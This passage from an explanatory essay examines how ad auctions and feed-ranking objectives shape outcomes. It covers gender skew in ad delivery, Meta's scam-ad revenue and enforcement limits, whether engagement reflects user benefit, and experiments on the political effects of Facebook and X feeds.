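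Men accounted for 55.0% of views in the clicks campaign and 48.6% in the conversions campaign, counting only views that Google could attribute to a man or a woman. The clicks campaign consistently leaned towards men, while the conversions campaign leaned towards men in some weeks and women in others. Men clicked on the ad more often, but women were slightly more likely to go on to use the site. The difference in clicks may explain why the clicks campaign leaned towards men, since a system set to maximise clicks does better by showing the ad to people who click. Corpus and Koenecke can't confirm this from outside Google. Still, clicks were a poor proxy for the agency's stated aim of useful contact with the site, and they also happened to favour men.

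They then tried to correct the skew by running separate campaigns for men and women with equal budgets. Spending was almost exactly even, but men still accounted for 52.2% of the views in the clicks campaign because views by women cost more. This method also leaves out everyone whose gender Google hasn't inferred, a group that previous research suggests includes more poor and non-binary people. A version that included them cost less, but reduced the male share only from 55.0% to 54.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Both versions cost more per view than the original campaign, so a public agency with a fixed budget will reach fewer people if it balances its ads this way.

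Imana and colleagues found a similar cost when the platform makes the correction. Meta's correction raises or lowers an advertiser's bid for particular viewers so that the people who see an ad more closely resemble those who could have seen it. The researchers ran 36 pairs of ads, identical except that one ad in each pair had the correction switched on, using audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and gender. They measured the gap between actual and expected audiences as the share of views that would have to move from one group to another to close it. For race, the gap was over 10% without the correction and under 10% with it in all 18 pairs. For gender, it was already under 5% without the correction in 15 of 18 pairs.

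But the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the ad after the correction. The researchers call this levelling down, because the system narrowed the gap without helping the group that had been missing out. When they instead divided the budget between groups, they reached more people in every group at lower cost. Each ad ran for one day on $20, so the exact percentages may not hold for large campaigns.

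Meta's correction was also stronger where the settlement required it. Without any correction, 60% to 65% of the hair ad's viewers were Black. That share fell to about 43% to 44% when the researchers labelled it as a housing ad, which the settlement covers, but only to 55% to 60% when they labelled it as an ad for jobs or credit, where Meta applies the correction voluntarily.

### Campaigns that run themselves

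Platforms now decide much of what advertisers used to decide. Under its lowest-cost setting, Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf and raises the bid when necessary to get results. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's software then controls all three terms in the total-value formula, and that Meta doesn't tell the advertiser what it bid for each viewer. Google's system for placing ads on other websites also works from goals, ranking ads by campaign targets, budget and quality, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*.

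The choice of audience has also shifted from advertisers towards the platform. With a Meta tool called Advantage+ audience, an advertiser no longer has to specify ages or interests. Meta finds likely customers from people's past purchases and browsing, and from the behaviour of similar people. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, attribute this change to enthusiasm about AI and to outside pressure. Apple restricted tracking on its phones. Legal settlements, and public criticism that advertisers could use targeting categories to exclude people, led Meta to remove thousands of those categories. Without them, the selection depends more on Meta's predictions, which can skew the audience without anyone choosing it and in ways that are harder for outsiders to see.

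Advertisers gain from letting the platform bid for them if it is better at finding customers, and a small business may lack the time and data to find them itself. But the platform is then the buyer's agent in an auction where it is also the seller. An advertiser can check the total cost of each sale and advertise elsewhere if that is too high, but it can't check whether a particular bid was higher than necessary.

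Users may have lost some control as well. Castleman and Korolova asked a random group of Facebook users to choose "See less" for ads about parenting or weight control, and compared them with users who did nothing. Among the 201 participants, the setting had no statistically significant effect a week later. The share of parenting ads did fall from 16.3% to 13.9% among those who used the setting, while it rose from 13.0% to 19.1% among the others. But with only 74 people using the setting, and at most 22 ads per person, the study was too small to show whether the setting has a weak effect or none. The researchers suspect the setting was built for a system in which advertisers picked interests from a list, and does little when they don't.

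Facebook's explanations of why people see an ad have a similar weakness. In Castleman and Korolova's study, two-thirds of the local ads, such as those for nearby houses or clinics, came with an explanation that gave only generic facts, such as that the viewer was an adult in the United States. They could not confirm that Advantage+ was the reason for the generic explanations, because Facebook doesn't disclose which ads use it.

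### Scam ads

An auction that favours whoever gains most from a sale will sometimes favour fraudsters, who can afford to bid high because they keep nearly everything a victim sends them. How hard a platform works to exclude them depends on how much revenue it is willing to lose. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters began publishing articles about this trade-off at Meta, based on the company's internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes reproduced the articles when the series won an award.

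In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. These included ads for fake shops and investments, illegal casinos and banned medical products. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and had counted many legitimate ads. He said the company had later found the true share to be lower, but he declined to give a new figure. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* also reported Meta's answer that the share is below 10%, without an exact number. In a separate internal document, Meta estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from ads with clear signs of fraud, which would be around 4% of its 2024 revenue. It showed users these ads an estimated 15 billion times a day.

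According to the documents, people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation treats a click as a sign of interest. In the auction formula, a click raises the estimated action rate for similar ads, so fraudulent ads score highest for the people most easily drawn in by fraud, unless the quality term lowers the score enough or a ban removes the ads.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. Such a threshold implies a view about which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability of fraud, H the harm of leaving a fraudster in place and C the cost of banning an honest business. Banning makes sense when

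p × H > (1 − p) × C

At p = 0.95 the two sides are equal if C is 19 times H. By setting the threshold there, Meta in effect treated one wrongful ban as being as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. Caution is defensible, because a wrongful ban can ruin a small firm that finds its customers on Facebook. But fraud victims don't set the threshold, and their losses don't appear in Meta's accounts unless a court or regulator makes Meta pay for them.

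From 2024 Meta charged suspected scam advertisers below the threshold more to win an auction, a practice known in the documents as "penalty bids". If Ad 1 in the earlier example is a suspected scam and Meta takes $0.03 off its score, its total value falls from $0.12 to $0.09 and Ad 2 wins. The suspect can still match Ad 2 by bidding $11, but it then pays $11 for each purchase instead of $8. So the penalty reduces the number of scam ads but raises the income from each one that remains. Stone said that in tests scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly. If so, the penalty was not a disguised way of making money from fraud, although it cost Meta less than a ban would have.

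Meta was also more lenient with larger advertisers. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some large spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Large advertisers run more ads, so they collect more strikes at the same rate of violation, which could explain part of the difference.

Meta's automated tools could make a scam ad more persuasive. Horwitz tested this by placing ads that asked whether people would like to earn 10% a week, a return of more than 14,000% a year. Another Advantage+ feature offered ten AI-generated versions, one of which asked whether the reader was tired of living "paycheck to paycheck" and promised a steady weekly income from a proven system. Meta suggested that he approve them all so that it could spend his money on whichever performed best, but he refused. The original ads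 reached more than 20,000 people, and over three dozen got in touch. The tool was maximising the response to an ad, with no apparent check on whether the offer could be true.

### What the revenue guardrail reveals

The most telling document about Meta's objective is from February 2025. According to it, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge urged caution and called the limit a revenue guardrail. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

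The team's task was to reduce scams as far as possible while losing no more than 0.15% of revenue. It could instead have been asked to keep as much revenue as possible while holding scams below a set maximum. The task it was given limits how much revenue can be lost but not how much fraud can remain.

The $135 million limit let the team remove more than $135 million worth of bad ads, because when Meta removes a winning ad, it sells the space to the runner-up. If the removed ad would have brought in $0.10 and its replacement brings in $0.09, Meta loses only one cent. If every removal worked like that, the team could remove $1.35 billion worth of bad ads for a net loss of $135 million. Meta had attributed 10.1% of its revenue to scams and banned goods, and at that rate such ads would have brought in about $9 billion in six months. The limit was 1.5% of that estimated total, but it could have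 allowed the team to remove about 15%.

Meta's executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. Unless other ads replaced them, losing these ads would have cost Meta 2.8% of its revenue, almost 19 times the guardrail. If Meta's plans were consistent, either it expected other ads to fill most of the gap, or other teams had their own allowances, or the limit was as soft as Stone says.

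A guardrail is also evidence of a company's priorities only if it stops something. Companies set similar limits to catch mistakes, and this one counted revenue from honest advertisers whom Meta had blocked in error. If the team had never come near 0.15%, we could learn little from the limit. To judge Meta's priorities, we need to know whether it rejected measures as too costly when it knew they would reduce fraud.

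It seems to have done so in several cases described in the later articles. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then asked the team to pause and later disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share had risen again to about 16%. According to a document, Meta paused the work because of a change of strategy and follow-up from Mark Zuckerberg. Stone told Reuters that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

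A case from May 2025 is harder to explain that way. Staff found 800 advertising accounts that had placed $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. Most of that money came from accounts with special protection from automatic removal. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the Chinese agencies responsible, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month, and wanted to check first that the ad growth staff didn't object. Stone said that these figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

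Meta also considered checking the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue from blocking those who remained unverified. Where the law required the checks, Meta's tests found that they immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29%. According to the documents, Meta decided to require them elsewhere only if lawmakers insisted. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that verified advertisers now account for 70% of revenue. Where Meta blocked unverified advertisers, their ads ran more often in other countries, so Meta recovered much of the income but the harm shifted to those countries.

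These cases suggest that revenue limited how far Meta would go against fraud. They don't show that Meta wanted fraud or cared only about short-term income. Meta planned to reduce fraud substantially, and by December 2025 it said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by well over half in 15 months. User reports are an imperfect measure, because people may stop reporting if nothing happens, and in 2023 Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports of scam messages.

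A company that cared only about profit might also have fought scams harder if it looked far enough ahead. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity operations, said that when people stop trusting ads, the ads work less well for every advertiser. He thought Meta could simply drop the agencies with the worst records.

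The documents suggest that the penalties Meta expected were too small to outweigh its revenue from scam ads. Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. According to one document, the company's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy. After the articles appeared, two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, and the European Commission formally requested information about Meta's handling of scam ads. Meta disputes the lawsuit's allegations.

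## Whether engagement measures what users value

When someone clicked on a scam ad, Meta's software treated the click as a sign of interest and showed that person more scams. Few people would conclude from this that the victims wanted to be cheated. But a common defence of engagement-based feeds relies on the same inference, that because people choose what to click on, watch and return to, a feed that maximises those actions gives them what they want.

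Ranking feeds by engagement makes people use them more. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds, and over the next three months those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures and summarises a workshop of researchers and staff from seven platforms. Several platforms told the workshop that in similar long-running experiments, the gap in use lasted for months or years. If ranked feeds made people's visits worse, we might expect some of them to have left by then.

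### When a longer session is a worse one

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how people could use a feed more and benefit less, even if the company wanted only to make them happy. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

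In the researchers' model, a person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and looks at one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the person moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. The content's value, v, is the average benefit of an item while the reflective side is still interested. Its span, q, is the chance after each item that the reflective side wants another. Its moreishness, p, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side. For each item they look at, the person also gives up W, the benefit of whatever else they could have been doing.

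A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective side has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the person gains v − W from each. In the second, the person scrolls on impulse alone for another p/(1 − p) items on average and loses W on each. So, on average:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. Then the reflective side wants five items on average.

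| Moreishness | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

As the content gets more moreish, engagement rises until the benefit is gone, and then the person quits. A company that measured only session length would see it rise steadily, with no warning before the person deleted their account. If the company instead keeps moreishness at zero and raises the span from 0.8 to 0.9, the person again views ten items, but the benefit is 10. The average session length is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from it which kind of content it is showing.

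Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since it may also be more enjoyable. If v in the example were 2 + 0.8p, the benefit would rise from 5 to 6 as moreishness went from 0 to 0.5, then fall to zero at about 0.9. Engagement would be a good guide to the benefit only up to 0.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish than the most beneficial content, or have both a longer span and a lower value. The second case requires no weakness of will. For example, someone with a dripping tap will spend longer on a ten-part plumbing course than on a two-minute video that solves the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

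The model cannot show how often real feeds meet those conditions. It also assumes that the reflective side correctly foresees how a visit will go. People who underestimate how long they will scroll could keep opening an app that leaves them worse off, and the company would never get the warning of seeing them quit. As one check, the researchers suggest asking people how long they wanted to stay and comparing the answer with how long they did.

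### What Twitter users said they wanted

Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

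Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the ranked ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers typically vary). But they rated the political tweets that the ranking had chosen 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The ranking also raised the anger that authors expressed by 0.47 standard deviations and hostility towards the reader's political opponents by 0.24. Readers felt angrier, by 0.27, but also a little happier, by 0.12.

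The result for all tweets supports the defence of engagement, but only weakly. In Twitter's own long-running experiment, people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, according to a paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Ranking therefore increased use a lot but only very slightly increased how much people wanted what they saw. These figures measure different things, though, and a slight improvement in every tweet could keep someone reading for much longer. The result for political tweets is harder to reconcile with the defence, because people wanted the political tweets that Twitter's software predicted they would act on less than they wanted the most recent ones.

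Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. They sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

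This may be partly fixable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility to the other side fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. They had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include. Their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

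### Experiments that hid toxic posts

Another way to test the defence is to remove something engaging and see whether people are better off. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues had 742 people install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, it also hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks. Text counted as toxic if software estimated that at least three in ten people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that they might leave the discussion. The extension hid about 7% of what the platforms would have shown.

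People then used the platforms less. Time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and time on YouTube by 6.8%, while the change on Twitter was too small to distinguish from chance. Facebook users saw 27% fewer ads. People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. Toxic posts were evidently holding some people's attention, so training a system on engagement would reward showing them.

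It is much less clear whether people were better off without the toxic posts. In a closing survey, the researchers found no significant effect on well-being or on how much people would pay to keep the extension. Only about half the participants answered, so the survey could have missed a real effect.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 4,120 people, who copied out sample posts as practice for a paid job. Those who got a toxic post were 18% more likely to open the comments under it, although this earned them nothing. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept to copy out 100 similar posts. There was some evidence that people wanted more money after a racist post than after a harmless one. Swearing did not change the payment people asked for, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining than its polite version. The 2025 paper concluded that engagement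 and welfare "are not necessarily aligned". The abstract of the version revised in May 2026 keeps the finding about curiosity but drops the one about welfare.

Even without clear proof of harm, the company's incentive is a concern. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that a platform funded by ads can profit from content that harms users if it keeps them there for longer. In the model, harm lowers what users will pay for a subscription, so a subscription service has no such incentive unless people are paying to be where others are.

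In a follow-up, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and gave 664 people standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression. Symptoms worsened by 0.15 standard deviations among people who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts was not the cause.

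Among the possible causes, the researchers found the largest change in loneliness. They suggest that hostile posts also tell people what their friends and allies are arguing about. In line with this, the harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for heavy users of Reddit, where people mostly follow topics.

Together, the two extension experiments give some support to the defence of engagement. Hiding toxic posts reduced use in the first and made people feel worse in the second, so use and benefit may have moved in the same direction. But more time on these platforms isn't necessarily good for people. In an earlier experiment cited in the 2026 paper, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks felt slightly better. Toxic posts also may not increase use everywhere. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026)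 reports two trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, in which filtering changed what people saw but not how they behaved.

### Quality ratings and surveys

Platforms already rank items partly by signals other than engagement, such as quality ratings. A quality rating is the same no matter who is viewing the item, and it often comes from paid raters or from software trained on their judgements. Facebook tested these ratings by removing some of them from the feeds of a random group of users. Removing the ratings that had held back clickbait and pages full of ads had the largest effect. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active.

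YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos followed the same course over three months. If either company had relied on a two-week test, it would have had reason to show people more junk. Most of the staff and researchers convened by Cunningham and colleagues believed that many quality ratings, when used in ranking, raise retention in the long run, but the public evidence consists of a few cases like these.

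One explanation comes from the model of the two sides, in which impulse can lengthen a session but the reflective side decides whether to open the app. Return visits should therefore reveal more about benefit than time spent does, except when people return out of habit.

Surveys are the other main signal. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using people's answers about individual posts. In a 15-day test, Facebook ranked political content partly by whether it predicted users would say a post was worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey-based predictions was associated with higher retention, but workshop participants knew of no clear public evidence for this.

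*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kuaishou model that learns from users' answers to one question, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The researchers kept those answers in a separate part of the model so that the far more plentiful clicks and viewing times would not outweigh them. In a seven-day live test in two parts of the app, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both, and the company's retention measure rose by about 0.04%.

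So satisfaction and engagement can rise together, at least for a week. The company surveyed only people who had watched for seven seconds or half the video, so the answers don't cover videos that people swiped away immediately.

Surveys about life in general rarely detect any effect. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with users who had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Either a major change of objective made little difference to people's lives, or the question was too imprecise to detect the difference.

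### Whether people can predict what they will like

Using stated preferences makes sense only if people know what they will enjoy, and psychologists have found reasons to doubt that they do. In one experiment, people predicted how much they would enjoy an event better from a stranger's report of it than from information about the event itself. Recommenders also rely on other people's reactions.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *You Know What You Will Like*. MovieLens, a film-rating website, had asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their eventual ratings, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger models that the researchers trained. Adding the members' guesses to all the information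 the systems had cut the prediction error by 26%.

The machines did better when predicting which of two films a member would prefer. The best machines were right 67% of the time and the members 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. For old films with many ratings, the machines did as well as the members or better.

These results show that people know things about their own taste that their past behaviour doesn't reveal. The results may not apply to a feed, because people choose films deliberately and only about 2% of the guesses were followed by a rating, presumably for films that people had chosen to watch. The outcome was also a stated rating, so the study can't settle whether ratings or behaviour better measure benefit.

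### The case for trusting behaviour

Supporters of engagement ranking can reply that the alternatives are worse, partly because platforms collect few answers from users. Kuaishou attaches its question to about 0.5% of views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of those, which is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of its prompts. Platforms fill the gaps with predicted answers, but one platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers, which means they account for about 4% of the variation in those answers.

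Users also tend to give flattering answers. Platform staff reported that they rarely get ratings below four on a five-point scale, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can also produce quite different answers, so a company can choose the question that supports what it already wants to do. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked the "good for the world" question because its answers matched other measures of misinformation.

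People may also state ideals that they don't hold, or that they hold only some of the time. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a test in which young adults browsed a mock feed and also divided a budget of coins among types of post according to how much they wanted to see them. The researchers recorded a gap when someone gave low-quality news one coin or none but engaged with it anyway. The two measurements alone can't show whether that person had a lapse, likes trashy headlines but would rather not say so, or wanted to know what their relatives were talking about.

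Even sincere people find it hard to describe what they want. *Compass* (2026) points out that building a feed entirely from stated wishes takes a lot of effort and loses the benefits of personalisation. Some researchers hope AI can help. In an experiment in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an AI interviewer asked people what they wanted to use a feed for and how they wanted to feel while using it.

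The most fundamental objection is that overriding people's behaviour for their own good is paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that what people want on reflection is what they actually prefer, but someone who plans to read about history and watches football clips instead may still have had a good evening. Overriding behaviour can also leave people feeling worse, as it did in the mental-health experiment, where researchers removed posts that almost anyone would call unpleasant, without telling people which ones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues now suggest that platforms label toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them.

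This objection is stronger against some signals than others. A quality rating replaces the user's judgement with a paid rater's, whereas ranking by the user's own answers only gives those answers more weight than the user's engagement.

Relying on behaviour isn't neutral either, because what people do depends on how the company sets up the choice. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. If choices revealed a settled preference, the two figures should have been close.

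Different actions by the same people can also give conflicting evidence of what they value. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system on Instagram that matches videos to interests users have declared. People liked 11.55% of the matched videos and 9.90% of other recommendations, but spent 10% less time on each matched video and skipped more of them within three seconds. This wasn't a randomised test, and the matched videos may have been shorter. Still, a company that ranks by likes and one that ranks by viewing time would disagree about whether those users got what they wanted.

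Some actions are probably better evidence of what users value than others. Staff at the workshop reported that deliberate actions, such as bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a long comment, tend to matter more for retention than quick ones. By that standard, X's heavy weight on copying a link is easier to defend than its smaller weight on seconds of viewing.

The evidence doesn't show that engagement ranking leaves the typical user worse off than a chronological feed would, and the Twitter audit suggests a slight gain. But the evidence undermines the claim that a user who clicks must have benefited. A company that wants to serve its users has to check engagement against what they say and whether they come back, especially for political posts and for anything people consume on impulse.

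## What changes for society when the objective changes

A feed can suit the person reading it and still harm people who never open the app. If it makes readers more hostile to the other political party, or more likely to believe something false, their neighbours and fellow voters live with the consequences. Economists call this an externality, an effect on people who took no part in the decision. Engagement doesn't measure externalities, and neither do surveys that ask users whether they liked a post.

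Researchers look for these effects by changing the ranking for a random group of users and later asking everyone in the study about politics. They most often measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Participants rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 80 and the other side 30 has a gap of 50 points.

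### Meta's 2020 election experiments

The largest set of experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election of November 2020. Meta ran them with outside academics and paid the costs. Meta could reject a proposed design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over the text, according to the researchers' press release (Scimex, *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*). Nearly 194,000 Facebook users volunteered, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

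*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which time on Facebook fell by a fifth. A random group of volunteers had chronological feeds for three months from 24 September. The volunteers were unusually heavy users. With the ordinary ranking, they spent 73% more time a day on the platforms than the average American user, and with the chronological feed they spent 37% more.

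The chronological feed also changed what people saw, but not consistently for the better. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources, normally about 2.6% of the feed, rose by 69%. Uncivil posts, normally about 3.2%, fell by 43%. Political content rose by 15%. Yet the researchers found no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or self-reported voting.

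Other teams in the project made narrower changes. One removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which cut political news by more than half. Participants knew less about the news as a result but were no less polarized. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 users and reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a treatment group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed.

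The project's newest paper, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment that removed about 70% of people's exposure to pages, groups and websites that repeatedly published falsehoods. It again found no effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had been seeing a lot of this content. But the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, as the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). A source also counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checkers had caught it at least twice, so the experiment did not reduce exposure to misleading sources they had missed.

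Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quotes Guess and colleagues as concluding that their results "rule out even modest effects". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, said the studies showed little evidence that social media causes harmful affective polarization. Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist quoted by Scimex, objected that the studies show only that changing the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change political attitudes.

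Some arithmetic supports Lensen. In Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham puts the effect of a month and a half of changed ranking at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise in polarization of 1.1. But if an effect of 0.03 recurred every month and a half and never faded, it would add up to 1.1 in under five years. Effects probably do fade, and Cunningham sees other reasons to doubt that social media caused much of the rise. He argues that these experiments were too small to test the theory.

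They also changed the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends still had the ordinary ranking and passed on what it showed them.

### The emergency changes

Facebook's ranking changed during the study. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, although the changes affected the feed they used as the comparison.

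In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Facebook dataset to estimate how much the emergency changes mattered. Untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is the 69% difference above expressed relative to the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may explain much of that gap, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

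We can roughly estimate how large that part is. If we set the amount of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed at 100, the ranked feed had 59. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59 / 0.76, or about 78, without them. The everyday ranking would then still have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. The changes came more than a month into the experiment, so their true contribution was probably smaller. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently, so any such estimate is imprecise.

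The dispute is mainly about what people saw, and it doesn't overturn the finding that their attitudes stayed the same. It does mean the comparison group had an unusually clean feed. More broadly, Bagchi and colleagues point out that researchers register their plans in advance but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could temporarily improve its feed.

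The episode is also evidence that a platform can reduce misinformation substantially by changing its ranking. Meta later reversed the changes. Bagchi and colleagues cite internal documents and interviews in which some employees say it did so for the sake of growth.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took the algorithm away from people who had been using it for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the reverse, turning the algorithm on for people who had not been using it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They worked without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the study.

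About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

| | Switched on (compared with staying chronological) | Switched off (compared with staying algorithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 1,206 | 3,759 |
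| Engagement with X | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |

Switching on the feed algorithm moved a combined index of all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, since Democrats' views hardly moved. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

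Gauthier and colleagues compared the contents of the two feeds to explain why the effect ran in only one direction. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. Some people then followed accounts that the algorithm had shown them. Among those who had switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

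A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so these new follows change it too. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore keeps seeing posts from many of the accounts they found through it. If the same thing happened at Facebook, Meta's volunteers had already built their lists of friends and pages under the algorithm's influence, and three months without it would not have undone that.

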